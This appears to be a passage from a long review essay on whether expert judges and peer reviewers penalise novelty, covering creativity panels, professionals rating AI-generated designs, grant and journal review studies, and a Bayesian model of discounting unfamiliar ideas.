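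Cseh and Jeffries want researchers to keep the technique, but to test these choices and agree on better standards. That would make studies easier to compare, but the judges on a panel could follow the most careful protocol and still share a bias.

A decade earlier, Kaufman, Baer and Cole had defended relying on experts, arguing that there is nothing better. Prize committees, for example, don't choose a Nobel laureate in chemistry with a checklist or by asking the general public.

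This defence is hard to answer in practice, because anyone who thinks a panel has misjudged a work needs a reason to trust another judge more, and that judge will usually be an expert too. But the argument can make it impossible for a panel to be wrong. If creative poetry is by definition whatever poets currently agree to call creative, then a taste for the familiar that all poets share cannot be a mistake. Kaufman, Baer and Cole do not go quite that far, because they accept that a field's judgements change over time, so a panel could turn out to have been wrong.

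### Works with nothing to compare them to

The technique works best with student poems and children's collages, which are easy to compare and have obvious experts. An unprecedented work may have neither advantage. Judges rate each work relative to the others in the set, so a poem that gets a 5 among students' poems might get a 2 among published ones. Researchers can link two sets by including some of the same works in both, but this doesn't produce a general scale. If a work resembles nothing else, the judges can only compare it with the nearest conventional works, and may end up rating how well it does what those works do.

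It may also be unclear who the judges should be. Under Amabile's guidelines, judges should be closely familiar with works in the field. Cseh and Jeffries suspect that some laboratory tasks have no appropriate experts. No profession, for example, specializes in thinking of unusual uses for a brick. When a work starts a new field, its creator may be the person with the most relevant experience. A funder could recruit experts from neighbouring fields, but whether such expertise makes people kinder or harsher to novel proposals is a separate question.

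A panel's verdict applies only to the time when the panel gives it. This hardly matters for a ten-minute poem that nobody will read again, but it matters a great deal for a work that could change the standards of its field, because the first panel has to judge it by the standards the work may replace.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If five judges give a work 6 and five give it 1, its average is 3.5, the same as a work that every judge finds middling. Johnson and Proudfoot's experiments suggest that this will happen more often to novel ideas, since people disagree more about their value. If many works in a set divide the judges, the researcher may conclude that the measurement has failed and discard the ratings. A funder who discarded divisive proposals could lose some of the ones most worth a closer look.

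### How much should novelty count?

Judges who receive no definition of creativity must decide for themselves how much weight to give novelty and usefulness. In the study mentioned earlier, in which 18 judges rated alternative uses for objects and completed drawings, novelty counted for two to three times as much as usefulness, judging by the figures quoted in *Evaluating Creativity*. At those weights, an idea one standard deviation more novel than average and one standard deviation less useful would still get a creativity rating about half a standard deviation above average. But usefulness affected the ratings of novel ideas much more than those of common ones, so the judges did not overlook it when an idea was novel.

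The weight people give to novelty and usefulness also changes with the purpose of an idea. The 121 participants in *Evaluating Creativity* rated alternative uses for objects and real suggestions for urban planning. Novelty contributed more to their creativity ratings for the object uses than for the planning suggestions, while usefulness contributed more for the planning suggestions. In an earlier interview-style study that the paper cites, people judging scientific ideas treated novelty and usefulness as equally important.

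Two panels could therefore agree exactly on how novel and useful every idea is and still rank them differently for creativity. Researchers can avoid this by asking for separate ratings, as in the mousetrap study. Automated scoring is a cheaper alternative, but it often measures only novelty.

### When professionals rate AI work

Separate ratings also show where experts agree and disagree. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-generated web pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The professionals came from Contra, a network of freelance creatives that also ran the study. They picked the output they preferred from each pair, explained why, and rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. They made about 15,000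 judgements across three stages of work, from first ideas to final corrections.

The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. They also tended to agree about obvious faults such as unreadable text. When several outputs were good enough to use, they relied more on personal taste.

The professionals' agreement also changed with the stage of work, rising for advertising images and falling for web pages. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when everyone ranks the outputs in the same order. For advertising images, it rose from .345 for first ideas to .549 for final corrections, as the professionals paid more attention to things they could check, such as typography. For web pages, it fell from .484 at the first stage to .293 for mockups and ended at .333. By then all the models were producing pages that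 worked, so there were fewer obvious faults to agree on. Each kind of output had about five evaluators, and five people ranking at random would score .2 on average, so the .293 for web page mockups was not far above chance.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that averaging this disagreement away would lose useful information. They want AI developers to make models reliable where professionals agree and let users steer them where professionals differ. This seems sensible for a designer who wants an advertisement in a particular style. But disagreement can also come from inattention, and researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the same outputs again to distinguish that from taste. Agreement can also have more than one cause. Professionals who all favour a clear page layout may be recognising good design or favouring what they see every day.

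The professionals did not rate novelty, so the results do not show whether they penalised unusual work. But the outputs and judgements are public, and other researchers could have a new panel rate how unusual each output is, then check whether the most unusual ones lost more often than their usability ratings would predict.

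## Do grant and journal reviewers mark down novel research?

Researchers have tested whether scientists mark down novel work when they review one another's proposals and papers. They usually calculate novelty from keywords or reference lists instead of asking people how original a work seems. Several studies of research grants have found that novelty counts against applicants, but a large study of journals found that it helps authors.

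### An experiment with 150 proposals

Boudreau and colleagues redesigned the first stage of a real grant competition at an American medical school. That stage drew 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease, each about six pages long and written by a single scientist. The twelve best won $2,500 each and improved their chances in a second stage, which offered $1 million in seed grants.

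The 142 evaluators were members of the school's faculty. They had published an average of 101 papers each, but only about a third had worked on hormone-related disease. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. They did not know who had written the proposals or what anyone else thought of them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between each evaluator and each proposal by comparing keywords. A professional librarian described each proposal with about 12 keywords from the standard vocabulary of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the team compared these with the keywords of the evaluator's own publications. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the team could conclude that distance caused the difference between the scores that near and distant experts gave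 the same proposals. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, after an adjustment for how generous each evaluator was overall.

The people who knew most about a topic were the harshest evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a proposal's merits may be easy to see, while its flaws take expertise to notice. The choice of evaluator also strongly affected the ranking. If the school had used only the scores from each proposal's closest experts, proposals would have moved about 32 places on average, although some of that movement is noise from relying on fewer people.

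To measure a proposal's novelty, the researchers took every possible pair of its keywords and calculated the share that had never appeared together in PubMed. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 6 of those pairs were new, the share would be about 9 per cent. They then ranked the proposals by this share.

Randomly assigning reviewers to proposals could not isolate the effect of novelty, because a proposal is equally new to the scientific record whoever reads it. Boudreau and colleagues therefore compared different proposals, adjusting statistically for their topics, their authors' publications and citations, and features such as the number of references. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 scores. Among these, the expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel (standard error 0.64), a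 difference about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6).

Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the overall decline came mostly from the most novel fifth. The evaluators apparently preferred moderate novelty.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, the correlation between novelty and scores was only −0.03, or about a quarter of a point between the least and the most novel proposal. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments explain almost as much of the variation in scores as the identity of the proposals does, which leaves little room for a hidden flaw that novel proposals share. When they added further adjustments, the estimate stayed between −2.7 and −3.1. But the 689 scores cover at most 72 proposals, which is not many for so many adjustments.

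Novel proposals may score lower because departing from established research itself makes a project less likely to work. No adjustment for other flaws can rule this out, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that it remains possible. They argue against it on the grounds that novel projects should have more varied outcomes, so if scores reflected true quality, those of novel proposals should have been more spread out, and they were not. This argument is not very convincing, because evaluators who agree that a project has a low chance of success will give it similar scores, however uncertain its outcome is.

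Self-interest is a less likely explanation. Evaluators who wanted to hold back rivals would be hardest on novel proposals in their own area, but the researchers found no sign that near experts penalised novelty more than distant ones. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of a point or two.

### Applicants with a history of novel work

The European Commission established the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined whether it did, using the novelty of applicants' earlier publications as a proxy for risk. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win a grant, especially if they were early in their careers, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council*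 (2022). This was also true among applicants whose earlier publications had been "high-gain", so the panels were not simply avoiding people whose risky research had failed.

Veugelers and colleagues also found that winning an ERC grant had no significant effect on how much risk senior researchers took. Early-career grantees took more risks afterwards, but only compared with applicants the ERC had rejected at the second stage.

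Workload may be part of the problem. The panels had so many proposals to assess that they took short-cuts, according to the analysis as described in Science Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk" proposals*. A reply, Science Business' *Novel ideas bold bets*, notes that the study covers only 2007 to 2013. It also defends the panels with examples of successful grantees, including some who started work on a prototype quantum internet, but these examples cannot show how the rejected applicants would have done.

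*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in all applications to a leading Swiss funding programme. Novel scientists were more likely than others to apply, but evaluators rated them lower on average and they were less likely to be funded. Ayoubi and Pezzoni, who worked on the study, acknowledge that they have not shown whether the panels' decisions were justified. The Swiss funder has since made its demand for novelty more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

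Both studies classify the scientists rather than their proposals. A scientist with a history of unusual papers may propose a fairly routine project, and a panel may mark it down for reasons unrelated to the plan's novelty. The medical school experiment avoids this problem because it measured the novelty of the proposals and hid the authors' names.

### Novel work and risky work

Veugelers and colleagues used novelty as a proxy for risk, but the title of their study changed from "risky" to "novel" research when it appeared in a journal in 2025. The distinction matters because *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that novelty and risk can have opposite effects on funding.

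Azoulay and Greenblatt studied the R01, the standard grant with which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) support independent laboratories. When an R01 runs out, its holder can apply for another round, and other scientists review the application. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 rounds of funding between 1980 and 2015, of which 45 per cent led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant had produced.

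| Kind of risk | How it was measured | Renewal rate in the riskiest decile compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | How much later research cites the grant's most disruptive paper while ignoring that paper's own sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
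| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other funded investigator in the same field and year was proposing to study | 4.0 points lower |

These comparisons adjust for the investigator's age, record and institution, among other things. The penalty persisted when Azoulay and Greenblatt also adjusted for the number of papers the grant had produced and the journals' prestige, although it shrank in some cases.

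They measured novelty separately, as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in PubMed within the previous three years. Grants whose papers were more novel were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Controlling for novelty hardly changed the penalty.

Testing a novel idea can carry little scientific risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and acid, but the idea was simple enough to test that Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself, and he developed gastritis. By contrast, Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours acquire a blood supply seemed so uncertain and hard to build on that few scientists followed it up for over a decade. By then, a follow-up study might no longer have counted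 as novel, though it would still have been risky.

The results have several limits. The data cover only investigators who had already won an R01, so they exclude anyone whose first proposal was too bold for the reviewers. They also exclude grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. An investigator who did not get a renewal may never have applied for one, although Azoulay and Greenblatt think most did. Azoulay and Greenblatt also had to infer the risk of the new plan from the results of the old one, because the NIH does not usually give researchers access to applications. They describe their findings as robust associations and do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rate.

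The penalty was generally larger for new investigators. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt also say that it was larger for novel areas of research, but this held clearly for only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out. They have since reworded their abstract to say, more cautiously, that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for novel research. The abstract also defines risk as something that investigators choose in advance. That definition suits pivoting better than extreme outcomes, since investigators can't choose how often other people will cite their papers.

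### What 49 journals accepted

Journals do not usually release information about the papers they reject, but Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained it for 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and for 6,785 sent to 47 physical science journals. They measured novelty by which journals each manuscript cited together. A pair of journals is conventional if papers in the field often cite both, and atypical if they rarely do. A manuscript's novelty score depends on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality score on its typical ones, so a manuscript with mostly ordinary references and a few surprising ones can score highly on both.

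On average, the journals accepted 32 per cent of the manuscripts. After adjustments, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. The difference for conventionality was larger, at 19.9 points. Manuscripts that were high on both generally did best, as was also true of consumer products.

Most of the preference for novelty came from the editors. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Overall, the reviewers neither favoured nor penalised novelty much, although those at the physical science journals recommended the most novel manuscripts slightly more often. When reviewers had liked manuscripts equally well, the editors accepted the novel ones 7 points more often than the others, and 18 points more often at *Cell*.

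Reviewers didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts either, whereas the people who judged business pitches and sandwiches did disagree more about novel ones. But Teplitskiy and colleagues used a rather coarse measure of disagreement. They counted a recommendation as negative only if the reviewer wanted to reject the manuscript, so a reviewer who asked for small corrections and one who demanded major changes counted as agreeing.

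A more serious problem is that the data omit many rejected manuscripts. The researchers needed a published version to calculate novelty, and they could not find one for 46 per cent of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. Suppose that a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If half of the 80 rejected novel manuscripts later appear elsewhere, the data will contain 60 novel manuscripts, with an acceptance rate of 33 per cent. If 70 per cent of the rejected ordinary manuscripts appear elsewhere, the data will contain 76 of them, with an acceptance rate of 26 per cent. The journal would seem to favour novel manuscripts by 7 percentage points, even though it accepted both kinds at the same rate.

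Nobody knows whether novel manuscripts disappear more often than others after a rejection. If they disappear less often, the study understates the preference for them. A much larger difference in disappearance rates would be needed to produce the 18-point gap at *Cell*. Teplitskiy and colleagues also had the original files of some *Cell* submissions, and novelty predicted acceptance among these too. They think the missing papers are unlikely to severely bias their results.

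Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) presents evidence from about 700,000 publications that journals take longer to handle more novel work. The delay could mean that reviewers are hostile, or that they simply need more time to understand an unusual paper.

### Why the results conflict

| Setting | What people judged | What counted as novel | How novel work did |
|---|---|---|---|
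| US medical school | Short anonymous proposals | Keyword pairs never seen in PubMed | Worse |
| ERC | Grant applications | The applicant's earlier publications | Worse |
| Swiss programme | Grant applications | The applicant, not the plan | Worse |
| NIH renewals | A new plan and the results so far | Keyword pairs up to three years old | Better, although risky work did worse |
| 49 journals | Finished papers | Rare pairs of journals in the references | Better |

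The studies may conflict partly because they measured novelty differently. At the medical school, a keyword pair counted as novel only if it had never appeared before. In the NIH study, a pair counted for three years after its first appearance, so a laboratory that adopted a fashionable technique two years after it appeared would still look novel. Reviewers may reward such work because it is topical. Azoulay and Greenblatt got similar results when they counted only pairs from the past year, but a technique can become fashionable within a year, so their measure may still mix unprecedented work with work that is merely up to date.

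In the journal study, Teplitskiy and colleagues also adjusted for breadth, the number of different journals a manuscript cited relative to the length of its reference list. Broader manuscripts were less likely to be accepted, so counting breadth as part of novelty would have made novel manuscripts look less successful.

Reviewers are also asked different questions. The medical school asked its evaluators only about impact. The NIH asks reviewers to consider five criteria, including innovation, so a novel application can gain points for that even if reviewers doubt it will succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that a cautious funder with a duty to support new ideas may prefer projects that look innovative without being very risky. That preference would explain why novelty and risk have opposite effects on NIH renewals. It does not explain the journals' decisions, where the researchers did not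 measure risk directly.

Editors account for some of the difference between journals and funders. An editor can overrule lukewarm reviewers for the sake of a surprising paper, and at *Cell* this seems to happen often. In an earlier version of the paper, Teplitskiy and colleagues report that editors differed in how they responded to novelty in manuscripts that both journals had reviewed, so the preference depends partly on who decides. By contrast, the medical school ranked proposals by their average scores, and the NIH institutes mostly fund applications in order of score, although their directors have some discretion. But editors can't be the whole explanation, because the medical school's evaluators themselves gave novel proposals lower scores, whereas the journals' reviewers were roughly neutral. According to *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of randomised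 studies of peer review, few experiments have examined how organisations turn individual scores into decisions.

The most persuasive explanation is that grant reviewers judge plans and journal reviewers judge finished work. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) modelled this difference mathematically in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, and Teplitskiy and colleagues use the model to interpret their own results. Reviewers in the model have no bias against novelty and want research that changes what scientists believe, but they can still reject a surprising proposal and welcome the paper that results.

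As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer values research by how much it changes her mind. She gives a surprising hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true and an ordinary one a 60 per cent chance, and an experiment can show for certain whether each is true. If both are true, her belief in the surprising hypothesis rises by 90 percentage points and her belief in the ordinary one by only 40, so she prefers the paper on the surprising hypothesis.

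When she reads the proposals, she doesn't know the results. She expects the surprising hypothesis to fail nine times out of ten, and a failure would move her belief by only 10 points, from 10 per cent to zero. On average, she expects the experiment to move her belief by 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 points. For the ordinary hypothesis, the average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points, so she prefers the ordinary proposal. The applicant may have good reasons to think the surprising hypothesis is much more likely than 10 per cent, but cannot prove it without the money to run the experiment.

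This account fits the medical school and the journals well, and the NIH renewals up to a point, since applicants for a renewal can show what they have already found. Teplitskiy similarly says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage in the early stages, when it is much less clear whether they will work. The ERC results are harder to explain this way, because applicants with novel and successful publications had already shown that they could make unusual ideas work, and the panels still selected them less often. Perhaps the panels wanted fresh evidence for each new idea, whatever the applicant had done before.

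The model shows that unbiased reviewers could produce this pattern, but real reviewers may still be biased. Familiarity bias might be stronger for proposals, because reviewers have no results to judge and must rely more on their impressions. Both explanations predict that novel work will do worse as a proposal than as a finished paper, so comparing grants with journals cannot distinguish them.

Scientists also choose what to submit. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers funded by Fast Grants, a private programme, in which 78 per cent said they would significantly change their research if funders' demands did not constrain them. Some would pursue more ambitious projects or test hypotheses that others expect to fail. If scientists keep such ideas to themselves, a study of submitted proposals will miss the strongest effect of reviewers' caution. The Swiss study found that scientists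 who do novel research apply more often, but they could be applying with their safer ideas.

Scientists may never write up a bold experiment that fails, so the novel manuscripts that journals receive come disproportionately from projects that worked. Grant reviewers judge proposals before the results are known, so they also have to assess the projects that will fail.

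## Does expertise reduce the novelty penalty or increase it?

At the medical school, the evaluators who knew most about a topic gave the lowest scores, but as far as Boudreau and colleagues could tell, they penalised novelty no more than evaluators who knew less about the topic. A judge's harshness, accuracy and treatment of novelty are separate matters, as a hypothetical example with four proposals shows.

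| Proposal | Fair score | Harsh judge | Inaccurate judge | Judge biased against novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (conventional) | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| B (conventional) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C (novel) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| D (novel) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

The harsh judge takes two points off every proposal but still ranks them correctly. The inaccurate judge gives both kinds of proposal the right average score but puts D first and C third. The biased judge takes two points off C and D only, so A ranks above C.

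Researchers sometimes confuse evaluators' harshness toward work close to their own field with a dislike of novelty. The medical school experiment found lower scores for proposals close to the evaluator's field and, separately, for novel proposals. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless cites it as evidence that committees are less generous to novel proposals close to their own disciplines.

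### What experts can see

Experts know what already exists, so they can tell whether something is new. Bavato (2020), in *With New Eyes*, gives the example of a life-size bull that the Dutch artist Paulus Potter painted in 1647. Most visitors to the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague barely glance at it, but Potter's contemporaries marvelled at it because artists normally kept canvases that large for religious scenes, aristocrats and historical events. A livestock expert might notice that Potter combined sketches of six animals of very different ages into one bull.

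Experts should also be better at telling whether a strange plan could work, because they know which methods are reliable and what others have already tried.

The best evidence that experts judge their own field more accurately comes from *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which linked almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Since reviewers tend to cite good scientists, simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused the effect of the relationship with the quality of the applicant.

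Li's solution relied on each committee having both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Suppose that three members of a committee have cited each of two equally good applicants. For one applicant, two of the three are permanent, and for the other only one is. Any difference in the applicants' success should then come from having more influential reviewers in their own area.

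Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so many preliminary results that applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they may publish it even if they are not funded. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, before a grant could have made a difference, and used citations to those papers to measure the quality of the applications.

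Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. Reviewers therefore favoured their own areas, but they were also better informed about them. The correlation between scores and outcomes was more than 50 per cent higher for applicants with at least one related permanent member. Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would reduce the quality of the research that committees funded by 2 to 3 per cent. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), the published version, concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

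Related reviewers at the NIH were generous, while near experts at the medical school were harsh. The NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together, unlike the medical school's evaluators. Perhaps experts see more faults in work close to their own but forgive them when they know and value the author. But in both settings, closeness seems to have improved accuracy. Boudreau and colleagues also suggest that the closest experts ranked proposals more meaningfully than larger, less expert groups did, especially the best ones.

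Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, likewise found that NIH committees could predict which projects would do well. Among more than 130,000 funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, even after adjusting for the investigator's record.

Neither NIH study shows how accurately experts judge unprecedented work. Li did not separate novel applications from conventional ones, and her measure of quality works best for research that scientists can nearly finish without a grant. An applicant with a very unusual approach may also have nobody on the committee who has cited her, so she would get neither the better-informed judgement nor the favouritism. Committees would also never see the ideas of students who, as Li said in an interview with the American Economic Association, may be put off entering a field that looks like a club.

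### How knowledge can get in the way

The opposite view is that experts understand new things through categories that fit old ones. Page Moreau, Donald Lehmann and Arthur Markman tested this with two experiments in *Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (2001). They compared how experts and novices responded to continuous innovations, which build on existing products, and to discontinuous ones, which work differently. A digital camera, for example, was discontinuous to someone who had learned photography on film.

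Experts reported understanding continuous innovations better than novices did, saw more net benefits in them and liked them more. All three differences reversed for discontinuous innovations. The medical school experiment, by contrast, did not find that expertise affects new things differently from familiar ones.

It is less clear that the experts were wrong. A keen photographer who saw little benefit in an early digital camera may have known how poor its pictures were. The experts' lower comprehension is stronger evidence that they were wrong, although experts may be quicker to notice what they don't understand. The experiments also tested what consumers want for themselves, so the results may not apply to reviewers, who can approve of a project they wouldn't want to carry out.

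Expertise could cause the problem, but experts did appreciate discontinuous innovations if they also had relevant knowledge from a second field. A photographer who knows computers, for instance, can think of a digital picture as a file, which makes it obvious that copying it costs nothing. A companion paper, *“What Is It?” Categorization Flexibility and Consumers’ Responses to Really New Products* (Moreau, Markman and Lehmann, 2001), similarly describes how people make sense of such products by borrowing from categories they already know. Someone who knows only one relevant category has little choice about which to borrow from.

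Experts may also pay too little attention to new information. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people with more prior knowledge learned less about a new product, even though they were capable of learning more. They failed to take in the information when they first encountered it, rather than misremembering it later. Wood and Lynch manipulated prior knowledge in two of the studies, so the result doesn't merely reflect the kind of person who becomes an expert. A reviewer who thinks she already understands a proposal could easily skim the part that makes it different.

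Inattention should be fairly easy to correct, unlike a lack of understanding. The students who judged advertising ideas recognised originality better after writing a report on it, and something similar might work for experts. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane uses the term cognitive entrenchment for the mental frameworks people use in their field becoming very stable. He argues on theoretical grounds that this depends on people's working environment and what they pay attention to, as well as on their expertise. If he is right, two equally knowledgeable people could respond very differently to something new.

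### Creators and managers at the circus

Berg (2016) compared creators of circus acts with managers, two groups who both knew the business well. He asked 339 circus professionals, including both groups, to predict how successful new acts would be with audiences. *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't* (Roberto, 2016) reports that more than 13,000 audience members evaluated the acts, so Berg could check the forecasts. Few other studies of novelty have measured so directly whether the judges were right.

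Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do but predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did. CU Management reports that much of this advantage came from recognising value in the more unusual acts. Creators lost some of the advantage if their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway, perhaps because they had learned the wrong lesson from that success.

Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn't your boss* reports that circus managers forecast no better than observers with no circus background. But the task was to predict what ordinary people would enjoy, which such observers can do fairly well by asking themselves what they enjoy. They would not have this advantage in judging a cancer drug.

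Berg attributes the difference to what the two jobs require, since creators have to come up with ideas and then evaluate them, while managers mostly evaluate. People who become creators may have had better or more adventurous taste to begin with, but Berg's laboratory experiment on the two roles also suggested that generating ideas helps people recognise good ones.

*Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes his broader conclusion that people's forecasts of new ideas will probably get worse, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. That is hard to reconcile with the NIH results and is probably too strong. Years of backstage knowledge may count for little in judging a circus act, which succeeds if strangers like it, but a research project can fail for technical reasons that only a specialist would notice.

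### Who sits on the panel

Most organisations leave such decisions to a group, whose members may know very different things. Criscuolo and colleagues studied how this affected funding for 556 research and development projects that employees of a large engineering consultancy proposed between 2006 and 2008. Senior managers and distinguished engineers sat on the firm's eight panels, which could fund all, part or none of each request. The panels fully funded 44 per cent and rejected 23 per cent.

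The researchers took 574 keywords from descriptions of the skills of 3,131 employees. For each proposal, they calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in these descriptions. A project could therefore count as novel because it was new to the firm, even if competitors had been doing it for years.

The panels preferred moderate novelty. Funding was highest at a novelty score of about 0.26, slightly above the average of 0.23. By the study's estimates, a proposal at the 90th percentile of novelty (0.38) would get only about 7 percentage points less of its requested money than one at the peak, but the most novel proposal of all (0.70) would get about 85 points less. (These figures come from a statistical model that does not cap the share at 0 or 100 per cent, so they are only a rough guide to actual funding.)

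Busy panels were less generous to everyone. The table shows what the estimates imply for a panel with a workload one standard deviation above average, and for a panel with average diversity of expertise rather than one standard deviation below average.

| Novelty of the proposal | Change with a heavier workload | Change with more diverse expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (25th percentile) | −25 points | −11 points |
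| 0.23 (average) | −18 points | −15 points |
| 0.38 (90th percentile) | −24 points | +1 point |
| 0.50 (rare) | −42 points | +33 points |

A heavier workload did the most harm to the most novel proposals, which fits the idea that unfamiliar work takes more attention to assess. But it also hurt conventional proposals more than moderately novel ones, so overloaded panels did not simply favor the most conventional projects.

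Diverse expertise on a panel helped only the most novel tenth or so of proposals. For the rest, it was associated with less funding, if anything. Criscuolo and colleagues argue that a diverse panel is more likely to include someone who understands at least part of an unusual project. That person might speak up for it, since panel members had to state their preferences to colleagues. The estimates are imprecise at the extremes, where there were few proposals. For panels much more diverse than average, they imply that funding keeps rising with novelty, which is hard to believe of any panel with a limited budget.

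The closeness of the match between a proposal and the best-matched panel member's expertise had no significant effect on its funding. The researchers did not test whether a close match helped or hurt novel proposals specifically. They expected panel members to back novel projects from their own office, but having a colleague on the panel helped conventional projects more. This may be because members did not want colleagues to accuse them of favouritism or blame them for a failure.

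None of this shows that the diverse panels chose better. Criscuolo and colleagues had no data on what the projects achieved, and nobody had assigned panels to projects at random. One panel member asked why the firm should research something that it would "never actually be able to implement". An engineering firm with a small research budget may be right to reject a brilliant idea for that reason.

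### Matching the judge to the work

Specialists seem to be the best judges of work that extends an established line of research. Their preference for their own area does harm, but the NIH evidence suggests that replacing them with outsiders would do slightly more. A funder could correct for a specialist's harshness or generosity by comparing each score with the specialist's usual scores. This would not remove a novelty penalty that specialists and outsiders both apply, as they seem to have done at the medical school.

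For work that combines fields, knowing a second relevant field probably helps a judge more than knowing the first in greater depth. Moreau, Lehmann and Markman found this in individual consumers, and the engineering panels suggest that a group whose members have different expertise can achieve something similar. But one person who knows both photography and computers can see how they fit together, whereas a photographer and a programmer on the same panel may each understand only half of the idea.

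People who make similar work may be the best judges of unusual work that has to please an audience, as long as it isn't their own. Berg advises organisations against completely separating creators from managers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016). We would need more evidence before applying this to research funding, because scientific reviewers already do research and many still mark down novel proposals.

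Work that departs from every existing field is harder to match with a judge, because it may have no close specialists and it may be unclear which second field would help. A diverse panel might give such work more money, and asking its members to identify what is new before they score the work might make them less likely to overlook the novelty. But the studies that compared judgements with later success did not include work of this kind, so they cannot show whether any sort of expert would judge it well.

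## Is marking down novelty a reasonable discount for risk?

A judge can have good reason to be cautious about an unfamiliar idea without disliking new things. First impressions of unfamiliar work are unreliable, and a sensible person gives them less weight.

Suppose a judge expects proposals to have a quality of 5 on average, and reading one gives her an impression of its quality that contains some random error. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her best estimate as

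$$\text{estimate} = m + \frac{v}{v+s}\,(x-m)$$

where *m* is the quality she expected, *x* is her impression, *v* is the variance of true quality between proposals and *s* is the variance of the error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a variance of 4 means a typical deviation of 2.) She starts at 5 and moves towards her impression, and she moves further if her impressions are usually reliable.

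Suppose both variances are 1 for a familiar kind of idea. An impression of 8 then moves her estimate from 5 to 6.5, halfway to 8. For an unfamiliar idea, the error might have a variance of 4, so her estimate moves only a fifth of the way, to 5.6. This is 0.9 points lower than for the familiar idea, even though she isn't biased. But if the true quality of unfamiliar ideas also has a variance of 4, her estimate returns to 6.5, because very good ideas are then more common and an impression of 8 is less likely to be a fluke.

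| Kind of idea | Variance of true quality | Variance of error | Estimate if the impression is 8 | Estimate if the impression is 2 | Ideas with an estimate above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8% |
| Unfamiliar, quality varies as usual | 1 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1% |
| Unfamiliar, quality varies more | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 24% |

This kind of caution raises the scores of unfamiliar ideas that seem bad as much as it lowers the scores of those that seem good, so it does not lower their average. But it matters a lot to a funder who supports only the best ideas. With a cut-off of 6, the judge would fund 8 per cent of the familiar ideas and either 1 or 24 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, depending on how much their true quality varies.

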